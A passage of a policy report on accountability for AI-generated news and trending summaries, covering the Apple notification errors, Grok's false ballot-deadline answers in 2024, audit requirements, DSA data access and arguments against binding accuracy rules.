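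The Journalism Trust Initiative, also started by Reporters Without Borders, is a standard for news outlets, and an outside auditor can certify that an outlet meets it. Certification covers matters such as ownership, editorial rules and how the outlet corrects mistakes, but not individual stories. A platform could use it to decide which news sites to trust, but not whether to trust a witness's post, because the standard applies only to outlets.

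In 2025 the EBU, which represents public broadcasters, and the newspaper association WAN-IFRA demanded that AI companies get permission before using news content, recognize its value, and make the original source visible, among other things. Each demand protects publishers and their articles. X could meet most of them by leaving articles out, as Musk said Grok would.

None of these standards directly covers a platform that summarizes its users' posts, and neither does the EBU's toolkit for grading AI answers.

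### When pressure changed a product

Two companies changed their products without a court order. The first case involved summaries of news alerts, not posts. Apple introduced AI summaries of iPhone notifications in autumn 2024. That December, the feature showed users a false alert under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC, which had never reported this, complained, and Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the feature.

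Apple first promised an update to make it clearer when AI had written an alert. More errors followed, including one that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. Later that year it brought the news summaries back as an option, with a warning that they could change the meaning of a headline.

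The second case concerned Grok. After Joe Biden left the presidential race on July 21, 2024, Grok falsely told users that the ballot deadline had passed in nine states and that the Democrats therefore could not replace him there. Users spread the answer on X and other platforms, and Grok kept giving it for more than a week. On August 5, the top election officials of Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Washington, Michigan and New Mexico wrote to Musk, asking him to send voters with election questions to a reliable site. Later that month, Grok began placing a link to Vote.gov, a government site, above its answers to such questions.

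Both complaints came from institutions that could easily prove the error. The BBC had its original alert, and the officials knew their own deadlines. Somebody whose post about a fire becomes part of a false summary may never find out, and has no comparable record or influence. The remedies were also narrow. Grok's link to Vote.gov helps with questions that have an official answer, but no comparable site covers what is happening outside a station.

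### What an outside audit would need

An auditor who wanted to measure how often summaries are wrong would need:

- a random sample of summaries, since the ones that reach the news are the worst
- every version of each summary, with the time it appeared
- the posts behind each version, including posts that the software considered and left out
- the time of each post, and a record of any that the author later deleted
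- a way to establish afterward what really happened

An auditor would need a fairly large sample. If the auditor checked 1,000 summaries and found serious errors in 5 percent, the true rate would probably lie between about 3.7 and 6.4 percent. With 100 summaries, the range would be roughly 2 to 11 percent.

Researchers can already collect part of this by requesting the same stories from X's developer interface every few minutes and saving each version. But the interface doesn't show how Grok chose among thousands of posts. X's developer rules also generally require researchers to delete their copies of posts that users have removed, which could destroy evidence an audit needs.

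Under the DSA, large platforms must let qualified researchers study public data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The platforms must also pay for an independent audit each year. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The fine was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, as PPC Land reports, and also for blue check marks that misled users.

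The Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). X is still fighting the fine in court. Because its risk reports leave out Grok, X might also dispute that a study of Grok's summaries concerns a systemic risk. American researchers have no comparable federal right to data.

Full Fact's public benchmark avoids the problem of access because anyone can question a chatbot. The charity intends to track chatbots over time, which would show whether new models make fewer of the errors it found in its trial. To produce an error rate, it will also have to publish how many questions the chatbots answered correctly. The same method won't work for trending summaries, because users can't choose which events a platform summarizes.

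### The case against binding rules

Opponents of stricter rules worry first about free expression. A law against false summaries would require someone to decide what is false while an event is still unfolding. A platform that feared a fine would probably drop every unconfirmed claim, including the many that later prove true. Most of the resolved rumors in the PHEME data turned out to be true. In the US, such a law might not survive in court. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, ruling that a lie doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false.

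They also worry about government influence over the news. The safest way to comply with an accuracy rule would be to follow official statements, but the official account of the Uvalde shooting was wrong. Enforcement can also become political. Poland's minister had good reason to complain about Holocaust denial, but a minister could use the same procedure against a summary that embarrassed the government. Villanueva notes that the FTC in the US set aside one of its AI orders because the order conflicted with the Trump administration's AI policy. The Justice Department has backed X's effort to overturn the EU fine, and the Commission has replied that making such laws is Europe's "sovereign right" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

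Strict liability for errors could also deprive people of useful warnings. In the earlier gas cloud example, it made sense to publish a warning that had only a 31 percent chance of being true. A company that did this routinely would be wrong about twice as often as it was right. If it had to pay for each false alarm, it would be better off publishing nothing. Readers lost little when Apple suspended its summaries, because they still received the original alerts, but people near a chemical leak may have no other alert.

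These objections are strong against rules that punish false statements, but much weaker against a duty to keep old versions of a summary or give researchers access to the posts behind it, since neither requires an official to decide what is true. Such duties would still cost money and raise privacy questions about deleted posts. Vergnolle doubts that the EU should keep adding rules before it enforces the ones it has. The Grok investigation supports that doubt, since it was still undecided more than ten months after it began, even though it concerns plainly illegal images of child abuse.
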